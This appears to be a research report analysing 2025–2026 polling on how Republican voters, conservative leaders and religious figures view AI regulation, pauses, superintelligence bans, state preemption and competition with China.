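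It would be surprising if more people wanted to stop a technology than wanted stricter rules for it, and differences between the questions probably explain why the figures are so close. Annenberg let people answer that current regulation was "about right". Data for Progress described a proposal and asked people to support or oppose it, which left those satisfied with current regulation without an obvious answer. About half of Republicans told AP-NORC in September that AI was developing too fast, the Los Angeles Times reported, so some supporters of a pause may not object to the present pace.

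The AI Policy Institute's survey allows a fairer comparison because the same people answered both kinds of question. Among Republicans, 83% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans before they can control it, but only 62% chose compulsory government review of advanced models over voluntary review. At least 21% of Republicans therefore supported the more drastic demand without choosing the milder one. Similarly, 52% said they were more concerned than excited about AI, so at least 31% agreed with the statement without being mainly concerned. Their agreement is better evidence that Republicans dislike the idea of uncontrollable machines than that they want a particular law.

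Republicans and Democrats differ less in polls on halting AI development than in polls on regulating it, which is encouraging for campaigners. They were 22 points apart when Annenberg asked whether there was too little regulation, and 26 points apart when ABC News and its partners asked whether the government was doing enough. On proposals to halt development, they were between one and 17 points apart. People's opinions of Trump affect their answers about the government's record, but affect their answers about whether companies should build superintelligence only if the pollster or the respondent brings him into it.

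Most Republicans who support a halt probably do not expect AI to wipe out humanity. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, so if 63% support a halt, at least 39% do so without seeing that risk as high. The Pulse of NH reported that majorities in every partisan group did see a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and eliminate many jobs. A pause on superintelligence would do little about jobs lost to systems already on sale, though some of its Republican supporters may have hoped it would.

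## How support changes with wording, arguments and trade-offs

Voters who support AI safety tests in one poll may stop supporting them when a pollster mentions the cost, names a rival country or offers a milder option. Several organisations have tested this by rewording their own questions or presenting arguments first. Their results suggest that most Republicans firmly believe government should check powerful AI, but are much less committed to any halt that might let China get ahead.

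### Eight ways to ask about oversight

In its June 2026 survey of likely voters, the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. In five, it asked people to choose between stricter and lighter oversight. In the other three, it described a single proposal, gave a short argument from each side, and asked people whether they supported or opposed it. The figures for 339 Republicans and 362 Democrats come from the institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which includes the full text of every question.

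| Version | Format | Republicans for oversight | Republicans for less, or opposed | Democrats for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safeguards, or no regulation | Choice | 77 | 9 | 82 |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | Single proposal | 72 | 14 | 72 |
| Formal review before release | Single proposal | 66 | 18 | 64 |
| Government testing for national security risks | Single proposal | 65 | 18 | 56 |
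| Review like that for new drugs, or a light touch | Choice | 64 | 24 | 76 |
| Required review, or voluntary review | Choice | 62 | 24 | 70 |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | Choice | 62 | 23 | 74 |
| Standards led by government, or by companies | Choice | 61 | 25 | 67 |

Republicans preferred oversight in every version, by at least 36 points. The question format had more effect on the gap between the parties. Democrats were five to 12 points more supportive than Republicans in the five choices. They were no more supportive of any proposal presented on its own, and were nine points less supportive of national security testing.

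One possible reason is that two of the single proposals described something the Trump administration was already doing or considering, so some Democrats may have been judging the president. The choices were mostly between government and AI companies, and Democrats trust AI companies even less than Republicans do.

The institute's report overstates Republican support in one place and agreement between the parties in another. One chart heading says that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but the chart omits five versions that 65% or fewer of them supported. The report also calls an 11-point difference over export controls the widest partisan gap in the study, but in the crosstabs Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to prefer a ban to no regulation.

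The eight results are only partial evidence for the institute's claim that support holds up when the wording changes, because the same people answered all eight questions. Someone who has just chosen a safety review will tend to choose it again, if only to be consistent. Pollsters can avoid this with a split ballot, which gives each wording to a different random group.

The most popular version of the question mentioned only the benefits of safeguards, such as stopping people from using AI to make bioweapons, although the institute says its central questions included the counterargument. The three single proposals did include objections, among them slower innovation and too much government control, and Republican support for them was 65% to 72%, compared with 77% for the most popular version. The policies also differed, so the objections may explain only part of the gap, but the lower range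 is a better estimate of support for testing and review.

### Bans, safeguards and no rules

The institute also asked voters to choose between pairs of three approaches: mandatory safeguards, a temporary ban on more powerful AI, and no regulation. Trump voters chose safeguards over no regulation by 74% to 10%. Like Republicans, most of them (56%) preferred a temporary ban to no regulation, but few (19%) preferred it to safeguards. The institute concluded that most voters want companies to deploy AI safely, and want neither an outright ban nor unregulated AI.

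That conclusion depends on the wording of the safeguards option, which would require AI models to include guardrails that prevent them from "evading human control". Anyone who takes this at face value has little reason to want a ban as well. But supporters and opponents of a halt mainly disagree about whether developers can build such guardrails for much more powerful systems. The institute's results show that voters prefer a working solution to a ban, but not what voters would want if nobody yet knew how to make the solution work.

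The word "guardrails" seems to attract support even where the rules have little to do with people's complaints. The institute asked whether companies should be able to build data centres in the respondent's community. When the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules, 49% of Republicans wanted to keep new data centres out. When the alternative included AI guardrails, 29% wanted to keep them out and 54% accepted them. The guardrails covered AI safety, security, transparency and help for displaced workers, none of which would lower electricity bills or reduce noise from data centres.

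Republican support for preemption was also lower when a poll offered a middle option. In Demand Progress's two-sided questions, at least four in ten Republicans favoured limiting states' power to regulate AI. When the AI Policy Institute offered three positions, 20% of Republicans said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, 20% wanted states to set their own rules, and 47% would let states regulate until Congress passes a federal law.

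Campaigners on both sides could count that last group as support. Together with the supporters of state rules, it makes up the 67% of Republicans who want states to have some authority for now, and the institute reported its national results this way. But 67% would also accept states giving way to Congress eventually, if the same group is counted with the opponents of state rules.

### Hearing both sides first

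The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation runs surveys it calls public consultations. Respondents read a briefing, judge the main arguments for and against a proposal, and then say whether they support it. Experts from each side of the debate review the material beforehand. *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives results by party for 3,610 registered voters surveyed in February 2024. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does the same for 1,202 adults surveyed in July and August 2025. Both samples came from opt-in panels.

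| Proposal | Republicans 2024 | Republicans 2025 | Democrats 2024 | Democrats 2025 | All 2024 | All 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before companies use AI for important decisions | 76 | 84 | 88 | 81 | 81 | 79 |
| Government audits of such AI once in use | 74 | 82 | 82 | 78 | 77 | 78 |
| Disclosure of training data to government on request | 67 | 77 | 81 | 76 | 72 | 74 |
| Ban on deepfakes (realistic AI fakes) in campaign advertisements | 83 | 83 | 86 | 78 | 84 | 80 |
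| Labels on all public deepfakes | 83 | 83 | 85 | 81 | 83 | 80 |
| Treaty against autonomous weapons | 77 | 75 | 85 | 77 | 81 | 74 |

National support for the first three proposals barely changed, but Republicans overtook Democrats as the more supportive party. Republican support rose by eight to ten points and Democratic support fell by four to seven. Trump had replaced Biden between the two surveys, and all three proposals give power to the federal government. Republicans' trust in the government as a regulator of AI rose over the same period, so they may have become more willing to let it inspect AI companies because their own party was now in charge. They backed these rules even though the White House had just published a plan opposing regulation of AI.

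In 2025, between 59% and 69% of respondents were convinced by each argument against regulating AI that makes important decisions, and between 77% and 84% by each argument in favour. At least 36% must therefore have been convinced by the weakest argument on each side. Many people evidently accept that regulation may slow innovation but still want it.

Support measured after people have read arguments on both sides is stronger evidence of firm opinion than support in a poll without arguments. But neither release reports support before the briefing, so we can't tell whether reading both sides raised or lowered it. The objections were also anonymous, and they might carry more weight coming from a president the respondents voted for.

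Support fell most, from 81% to 74%, for the treaty against autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control. Democrats account for much of the drop. Their support fell eight points, compared with two among Republicans. Support must also have fallen among independents, because the national figure in 2025 was lower than either party's. If independents were a quarter of each sample, their support fell from roughly 81% to 68%.

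Some of the decline may come from the change from registered voters to all adults, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. If about a fifth of adults are unregistered, as in Marquette's April 2026 poll, and registered voters had not changed their minds, support for the treaty among unregistered adults would have to have been only about 46%. And support for the other proposals changed by four points or less between the same two samples.

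### The cost of falling behind China

Politico's September 2026 poll came closer to Trump's argument. The London firm Public First interviewed 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September, as Trump was rejecting Amodei's call for a slowdown. Blaze News, a conservative outlet, published the results broken down by respondents' 2024 vote. The fourth row is the sum of the three above it.

| Answer | All adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
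|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| AI poses a significant risk of destroying humanity | 20 | 17 | 26 |
| AI poses a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 26 | 27 | 29 |
| Any of these three | 63 | 61 | 72 |
| Pause AI development to reduce the risks | 48 | 44 | 58 |
| Continue AI development | 31 | 40 | 28 |
| Don't know | 22 | 16 | 13 |

Trump voters were about as likely as Harris voters to see the destruction of humanity by AI as almost certain, but much less likely to favour a pause in development. At least 17% of Trump voters saw a moderate or greater risk and did not favour a pause. Trump voters favoured a pause by four points, but if the sample included about 700 of them, that lead has a margin of error of about seven points, so support and opposition were effectively tied. Harris voters favoured a pause by 30 points.

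Politico attributed the difference to competition with other countries. As Goddard quotes it, respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. Blaze News does not give the wording of the question, so it is unclear whether the question behind the 44% mentioned other countries.

Support appears to have been similar earlier, in Politico's spring poll. An average of its figures for MAGA and other Trump voters, weighted by the size of each group, suggests that about 47% of Trump voters preferred making AI safe even if China developed it faster.

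About three-quarters of Republicans chose safety when pollsters set it against innovation, but support among Trump voters falls below half when the trade-off is losing to China or the proposal is a pause. The polls that found this large a drop changed both the trade-off and the measure, because a pause is more drastic than a safety rule. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Republicans still chose safety reviews by 62% to 23% after reading that some leaders wanted American companies to stay ahead of foreign competitors, so a mention of foreign rivals does not by itself turn most Republicans against oversight.

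How a question presents competition with China matters as much as whether the question mentions it at all. AP-NORC asked people to rate goals for AI separately. Slightly under half of adults called competing with China extremely or very important, far fewer than gave that rating to keeping AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times. Someone can call both goals very important without choosing between them. Politicians usually have to choose, so a question that forces a choice is a better guide to how the argument would go in a campaign.

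International agreements could in principle remove the trade-off, since rivals would slow down too. Support for them then depends largely on whether voters expect China to comply. The AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards with other countries and included the objection that adversaries like China would "continue developing AI without restrictions". Among Republicans, 49% were in favour and 33% opposed, which was less support than they gave any of the eight versions of federal oversight. Yet 75% of Republicans supported the weapons treaty in the University of Maryland's survey after reading that limits on the United States could help its enemies.

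The difference could be due to the treaty's subject, since weapons that choose their own targets are easy to fear, or to the fact that the treaty came with an international agency to enforce it. A pollster could test the second explanation by asking a random half of Republicans about a pause by the United States alone, and the other half about a verified pause that included China.

Fear of China can also increase support for controls. In the same survey, 72% of Republicans supported restricting exports of AI software and hardware to adversary nations, and 71% supported requiring AI companies to protect their systems from foreign governments. When the institute asked which goal mattered more, 74% of Republicans chose keeping powerful AI out of enemies' hands and 15% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Campaigners are therefore likely to do better with Republicans if they describe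 regulation as a way to protect American technology rather than as a slowdown.

### Quotations without names

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports an Institute for Family Studies survey of almost 6,200 voters, with a national sample and larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. Respondents read statements by five public figures, in random order and without the speakers' names, and said whether they agreed.

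Pope Leo XIV's call for people who build AI to make moral discernment part of their work got the most agreement, at 60% nationally. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who often attacks technology companies, had described AI as working against "the working man" and in favour of a rich elite, and 44% agreed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, got 38% agreement for his hopes about scientific progress, and 35% agreed with David Sacks that government should clear away red tape. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen got the least agreement, at 32%, for calling AI perhaps the best thing civilisation has created and its development a moral obligation.

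The comparison is uneven because the statements differ in strength as well as direction. Hardly anyone would object to moral discernment, while Andreessen's claim is about as bold as an enthusiast could make. Hawley's statement is a fairer match for Andreessen's because both are extreme, and the gap between them was 12 points rather than 28. Toscano and Stone say voters plausibly reject Andreessen's statement on balance, but 32% agreed with it and 31% disagreed. Altman's optimistic statement had 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing, so voters do not appear to reject every hopeful message about AI.

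On Altman's and Sacks's statements, 44% of respondents took neither side, as did 37% on Andreessen's. The results are for all voters nationally, so they do not show what Republicans thought of a Republican senator's words or what Catholics thought of the Pope's.

A message test of this kind shows which sentences people will agree with. To show whether a message changes anyone's mind, researchers need a control group, meaning people chosen at random who read nothing about AI before answering the same policy question. The effect of the message is

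effect = support among those who read it − support in the control group

A balanced test would also give a third group an equally strong message from the other side, and a fourth group both messages, because voters in a real campaign usually hear both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect among Republicans, researchers would need about 1,570 Republicans in each group, more than the entire sample in most of the polls on AI.

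Toscano and Stone cite respondents' comments as evidence that their survey was neutral. Dozens of respondents criticised AI, and some complained that the questions favoured the industry. This is weak evidence, because people who hate AI have the most reason to comment, and they could find even a survey slanted against AI too kind to it.

### Candidates for and against AI rules

The same survey included a randomised experiment. Each respondent was told that a Republican or Democratic candidate in their district held one of three positions, and said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. The positions were making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, and speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. The party and position were assigned at random, so a difference between positions can't come from differences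 between the people who read them.

Trump voters favoured Republican candidates who would make companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about the other two positions, but their reaction to federal preemption of state laws depended on where they lived. Republican-aligned voters turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, but favoured such candidates in the most Democratic states. Republicans in Democratic states may see a federal law as protection from their state legislature, while those in conservative states may see it as interference with legislators they elected.

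The result for conservative states is tentative. Toscano and Stone grouped the 50 states by Trump's vote share after noticing that Republicans in their six focus states differed from those elsewhere, and patterns found this way are more likely to be chance than ones predicted in advance. Figures for single states are rough. If 500 Republican-aligned voters in a state took part, about 170 saw each position, and if six in ten of those said it would affect their vote, the margin of error on the balance of opinion would be about 12 points. Toscano and Stone also acknowledge that people are poor at predicting what would change their vote.

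In its announcement, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, the Institute for Family Studies went further, saying that Trump voters in these states will oppose Republicans who push policies to accelerate AI. The experiment supports this for preemption, but Toscano and Stone found at most "extremely modest" negative effects for candidates who wanted faster permits for power plants.

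This resembles an experiment on elite cues, but it measures how a position on AI changes voters' opinion of a candidate, rather than how a politician changes voters' opinion of AI.

### The party in power

Polls taken over time give indirect evidence about cues. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks American opinion daily, found that Republicans' average support for AI development overtook Democrats' in December 2024 and stayed higher. This was a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, but before Trump took office. The author suggests that people may be more willing to support powerful new technologies when their own party holds power.

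The timing makes it unlikely that Republicans were reacting to Trump's AI policies, though his campaign or his new allies in the technology industry may have influenced them. Support for AI development fell over the whole period, and the trend differed between the parties. The project tracks opinion without random assignment, so it cannot separate the effect of the election from other events that winter.

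Support for the general idea of regulating AI seems to depend less on politics. A study of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation. Neither ideology nor trust in government predicted the answers, but people who saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it were more supportive. On average, respondents also favoured safety over innovation and international rules over national ones. The estimates combine the United States with countries such as China and India, so they could hide an ideological divide among Americans. The AI Policy Institute's survey similarly found small party gaps on the general idea of safeguards, though Republicans were less supportive of international standards.

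### Thinking about God

Eight experiments in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) seemed to show that religion makes people more accepting of AI. They used priming, in which researchers prompt a thought and then measure its effect on something else. Thinking about God made people more willing to follow recommendations from AI rather than from other people. The recommendations concerned films, financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners, according to the Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*. Cutright's explanation was that thinking about God reminds people how small humans are, which makes human advice seem less special. The paper also found a matching pattern in data on 53,563 people in 21 countries who could use automated financial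 advisers.

Other researchers could not reproduce the effect. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, following the original procedures closely. FORRT's entry on the paper in an online atlas of replication studies, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, classes the replication as failed. The correlations between thinking about God and relying on AI were between 0.00 and 0.03 in at least four of the five experiments. A correlation of 0.03 would account for less than a tenth of one per cent of the variation in people's answers.

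Moore and colleagues did not repeat the three other experiments and could not say why the results differed. In *Reply to Moore et al*, the original researchers, Karataş and Cutright (2024), suggested that the difference might come from how well participants followed the instructions or what they already thought of AI. Both reasons are plausible, since opinion of AI had soured by 2024 and online participants often skim. But analyzing only the people who followed instructions loses part of the benefit of random assignment, because careful participants may differ from careless ones in other ways. The effect is poor evidence about what churchgoers think of AI until a new experiment reproduces it, and it does not concern regulation.

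*God or the Machine* (2026) linked stronger religiosity with more negative attitudes towards AI in two studies, one of them a survey of 411 religious Americans. Its results suggest that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature may help explain the link. Barna, by contrast, had found that practising Christians were more positive about AI than other adults. The two findings need not conflict, because the survey of 411 compared more and less devout believers, not believers with other adults. Both findings are correlations, so neither can show that faith caused the difference in attitudes.

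Reading about AI may also affect people's faith. In the last study in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, researchers randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances either in AI or in other sciences, and those who read about AI reported weaker religious conviction afterwards. The researchers were testing for a temporary change, so this does not show that AI makes people leave their churches. But a survey that asks about AI before religion could slightly reduce the number of people who call their faith very important, and so change who counts as a practising Christian.

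## Whether conservative leaders speak for their voters and congregations

Conservative leaders disagree with one another about AI at least as much as they disagree with their voters. Trump dismisses warnings of an AI catastrophe, while some of his best-known supporters in broadcasting and the churches have called for a ban on superintelligence. Voters can follow either group, so anyone who claims that Republican elites have lost touch with their voters on AI has to say which leaders and which issue they mean.

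### The administration

Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws included a provision that could appeal to conservatives who care little about the AI industry. The order created a task force to sue states and limited their broadband money. In it, Trump also told officials to look for state laws that force ideological bias on AI models or make them alter truthful answers, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A Republican who wants strict safety tests could support that provision. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

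Trump was due to sign an order on AI safety tests on 21 May 2026 but postponed it that day, saying he disliked parts of it and did not want to weaken the American position against China (Reuters, *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*, 2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the delay to overnight pressure from technology figures including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical order, which asks developers to let government agencies test their most capable models for cybersecurity risks for up to 30 days before release. Taking part is voluntary, and both versions ruled out compulsory licensing or approval.

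On September 13, Trump conceded that some regulation was needed. The next day he posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He was milder when he spoke to a conference by phone that same day, saying the country had to be "a little bit careful" but would not "stop an industry", according to *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* from the Christian broadcaster CBN.

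Other leading Republicans supported him. Mike Johnson, then Speaker of the House, told CNN that rushing to regulate AI would lose the race to China, and Sacks suggested that companies worried about the pace could slow down on their own (The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*). The voluntary accord that Trump and the companies signed two weeks later also relied on the companies to police themselves.

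After the Republicans lost the midterm elections, Trump wrote that he stood completely behind "super intelligence" and would work with states that wanted to get rich from it. Lidovky.cz's *Budu spolupracovat se státy, které chtějí zbohatnout díky AI, napsal Trump* treats the post as being about data centres. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the post did not endorse superintelligence in the technical sense.

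### Republicans in Congress and the states

Republican senators were less united against preemption than the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 suggests. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, a senator who favoured it had little reason to go on record defending it. Republican leaders tried again within months, and by January 2026 they had twice failed to attach preemption to bills that Congress had to pass, according to *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). The vote is good evidence that this moratorium had become a liability, but weak evidence about senators' views on a national AI law.

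Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium, later released a large AI bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Its full title refers to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". Her two positions are consistent if she objected to blocking state rules before Congress had any to replace them. Josh Hawley makes a different complaint, that AI harms working people and serves a rich elite. A listener could accept this without believing that AI might escape human control.

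Some Republican candidates also departed from Trump in the autumn campaign. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, wanted to slow AI development so government could catch up, and called for a one-year halt to new data centres in the state. In Texas, Ken Paxton campaigned on restricting how chatbots interact with minors but had not commented on the safety risks of the leading AI companies' work, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). Candidates in contested states need independents as well as Republicans, so their positions suggest what campaigns thought the whole electorate wanted.

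A Republican primary is a better test of opinion within the party, and Utah held one in June 2026. Doug Fiefia, a state representative, had written a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. A House committee passed it without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. In the June primary Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5% (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The result shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win easily among Republicans, but this was one district, and primary voters choose between candidates for many reasons, so it was not a vote on AI safety.

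Fiefia was also one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. At a panel in December, he said states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He plans to bring his bill back.

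### Broadcasters and church leaders

The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement include people whom many Trump voters follow, such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, who now hosts a political podcast, and Glenn Beck, a conservative talk-show host. The religious signatories include Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. That month, Sacks accused the AI company Anthropic of "fear-mongering", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

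Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the institute, took the signatures as further evidence that concern is strong among the religious right. The signatures show that some of its leaders are concerned, but the surveys of churchgoers did not test whether those leaders' congregations share the concern.

Moore and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals when he signed, both wanted AI development to continue in some form. Hardin quotes Moore as wanting to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" that cure diseases and solve practical problems. Moore objected to "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", which he called immoral as well as dangerous. Kim also wanted people to use the technology without building machines they could not control.

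The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted a resolution on AI in June 2023. It urged government and industry leaders to develop, regulate and use the technology with great care, on the grounds that human beings have a unique place in God's creation. It did not call for a halt, and it predates most of the AI developments that now alarm people.

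Pope Leo XIV, the first American pope, has made AI a theme since his election. In May 2025 he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII wrote about workers in the industrial revolution, and that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. Benanti signed the superintelligence statement on his own behalf, so his signature does not commit the Pope to a prohibition.

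### Comparing leaders with Republican voters

The table compares the two camps' positions with Republican opinion on the four issues of AI policy. It also covers data centres, because that is the issue where Trump is furthest from his most loyal supporters.

| Issue | Trump and his administration | Conservative critics | Republican opinion, 2026 | Who matches the voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal oversight | Voluntary tests; companies police themselves | Rogers wants a national security framework; Fiefia wants federal action on catastrophic risks | 62% prefer required review of advanced AI, 24% voluntary review | Critics |
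| Preemption | Stop states from regulating AI | Fiefia opposes broad preemption; Blackburn wants a national law | 47% would let states act until Congress does; 20% would always let them, 20% never | Critics, until Congress passes a law |
| Speed | No slowdown | Rogers wants to slow down | 54% say AI is developing too fast, but Trump voters split 44–40 on a pause | Neither clearly |
| Superintelligence | AI takeover is a hoax | Bannon, Beck, Moore and Kim want a prohibition until it is safe and the public supports it | 63% support a ban combined with a wider pause | Critics, depending on wording |
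| Local data centres | Build them | Rogers wants a one-year halt in Michigan | 52% oppose one nearby, 18% support it | Critics |

The clearest mismatch between conservative leaders and their voters is over federal oversight. On 10–11 June, eight days after Trump signed his order for voluntary tests, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between required and voluntary government review. Fewer than one in four Republicans preferred the voluntary approach. The institute favours AI safeguards and wrote the question, but the 38-point margin is too large for favourable wording to be the likely explanation.

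Trump has a better claim to speak for Republicans on preemption than most polls suggest. Few Republicans want to stop state rules immediately, as his 2025 order aimed to do, but a national law with its own rules would suit the largest group in the table. Blackburn's stated aim of ending differences between states through federal legislation comes closest to that group's view. Fiefia, who wants states to keep authority over several subjects permanently, is closer to the 20% who would always let states make their own rules.

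Both camps have some support within the party on how fast AI should develop. In a poll that CNBC published in October, nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% favoured a pause, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). That supports Trump's refusal to slow down. But the more popular answer assumed that Congress was writing rules, which Trump and Johnson were resisting. If the two options reported were the main ones, respondents could not choose continued development without rules.

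In CNBC's poll, MAGA supporters preferred continued AI development to a pause by two to one. This does not necessarily conflict with Bannon's statement, which concerns superintelligence and would leave most AI products alone. A MAGA supporter could favour continued development and still agree with Moore that companies should build useful tools but not smarter-than-human machines. The AI Policy Institute found that 83% of Republicans favoured something close to this, though its question was leading. The president represents voters with this combination of views on continued development, and the statement's signatories represent them on superintelligence.

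Trump's word "hoax" also doesn't match the views of most of his voters, who told Politico in September that they saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Few thought that outcome almost certain, so their views are just as far from the starkest warnings from the other side. The October poll by ABC News and its partners found Republicans almost evenly divided, with 51% calling AI good for society and 47% calling it bad (The Pulse of NH).

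In August Trump wrote that communities that opposed data centres "want to be backwards and poor", ABC News reported. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that even the strongest MAGA supporters opposed one in their own community, by 42% to 25%. CNBC, which worded the question differently, found a similar split among MAGA supporters, with 40% opposed to one within ten miles of home and 29% in favour. These figures measure opposition to nearby data centres, and some of those opposed may want the country to build more elsewhere.

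### Whether Republicans follow Trump on AI

There is little sign that Republicans' demand for AI regulation fell after Trump's posts of 14 September, as it should have if they took their views on AI from him. National polls from before and after the posts found similar majorities of Republicans who wanted more regulation or thought that government did too little. The pollsters used different questions, so a fall of a few points could be hidden, but a large one would probably show.

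The president's influence in the other direction is also hard to find. Republican support for government testing in May was high whether or not the pollster attributed the plan to him, which suggests that many Republicans already wanted safety tests.

Many Republicans had no firm view of Trump's record on AI even the day after the "hoax" posts, when the *Trump and AI* poll began. In that poll, 77% of Republicans approved of the president and 40% approved of what he was doing on AI, so at least 37% approved of him without approving of his actions on AI.

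However, only 18% of Republicans disapproved of Trump's AI policy. The poll's totals imply that between 15% (73% + 42% − 100%) and 42% of Republicans put safety first themselves but thought Trump put innovation first. The published results do not show how the answers overlap. If the share was 15%, they could be largely the same people who disapproved of his policy, but if it was 42%, most of them approved of it or had no opinion.

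Other voters are much harsher. In the same poll, 52% of all likely voters disapproved of Trump's AI policy and 19% approved. Even if Republicans made up 40% of the sample, they would account for only about seven of the 52 points. UMass Poll found that 57% of adults thought he had handled AI poorly, up seven points from March, and AP-NORC put disapproval at 67%. The figures vary partly because *Trump and AI* let people answer that they were unsure, and 29% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 73% disapproved.

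The Los Angeles Times reported, however, that few Americans thought either party had the advantage on AI. Discontent with Trump has not yet led to confidence in the Democrats on AI, which gives Republican critics of the White House some opportunity to claim the issue.

### Whether the Pope can move American conservatives

Pope Leo, an American who talks about work and human dignity, might seem able to reach conservatives whom AI companies and Democrats cannot. PRRI's *Competing Visions of America at 250*, a May 2026 survey, measured how favourably Americans viewed Leo and Trump. The last column of the table below shows the smallest share of each group that must have viewed both men favourably, calculated by adding the percentages who viewed each man favourably and subtracting 100.

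| Group | Favourable to Leo | Favourable to Trump | At least this many favourable to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Catholics | 75 | 46 | 21 |
| Catholics who attend Mass weekly or more | 77 | 37 | 14 |
| Republican Catholics | 67 | 76 | 43 |
| All Republicans | 47 | 79 | 26 |
| White evangelical Protestants | 41 | 67 | 8 |

Republican Catholics are Pope Leo's best audience on the right. Two-thirds like him, and at least four in ten like both him and Trump, so they usually don't have to choose between the two. They like Trump slightly more, which makes the Pope's influence most doubtful where he and the president openly disagree. Non-Catholic Republicans are less receptive. Only about 40% of them view Leo favourably, assuming a quarter of Republicans are Catholic.

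Catholics can view a pope favourably without accepting his politics. Leo had publicly criticised the treatment of immigrants in the United States before PRRI's interviews, yet 54% of white Catholics viewed Trump's handling of immigration favourably. At least 29% of white Catholics therefore liked both the Pope and the policy he had criticised. The parties had argued about immigration for years. AI is a newer issue, and many Republicans have no settled view of Trump's record on it, so the Pope could influence opinion more on AI than on immigration.

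The Pope would also need to ask for something specific. His call for AI's builders to exercise moral discernment was popular with voters who read it without his name, but people can want engineers to have a conscience and still oppose a federal regulator. A pollster could measure his influence by showing the same sentence to three random groups, attributed to the Pope, to Trump or to no one, and then asking each group about compulsory safety tests. PRRI's figures suggest that the Pope's name would increase support among white Catholics and might reduce it among white evangelicals.

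Moore and Kim are more natural messengers to evangelicals, but their signatures will reach churchgoers mainly if pastors repeat the argument, and few pastors feel comfortable teaching about AI. Even if pastors were united, they would be trying to persuade congregations that currently like AI more than pastors do.

### Measuring the gap directly

Public statements and votes are an imperfect guide to what Republican leaders believe. A senator may stay silent to avoid a quarrel with the president, and a candidate may call for a slowdown because it polls well. An anonymous survey of Republican officials, donors and congressional staff would measure the gap between leaders and voters more directly if it repeated a question from a poll of Republican voters word for word. It could also ask officials to guess what share of their own voters want compulsory testing, which would help distinguish officials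 who support weak rules out of conviction from those who wrongly think their voters demand them.

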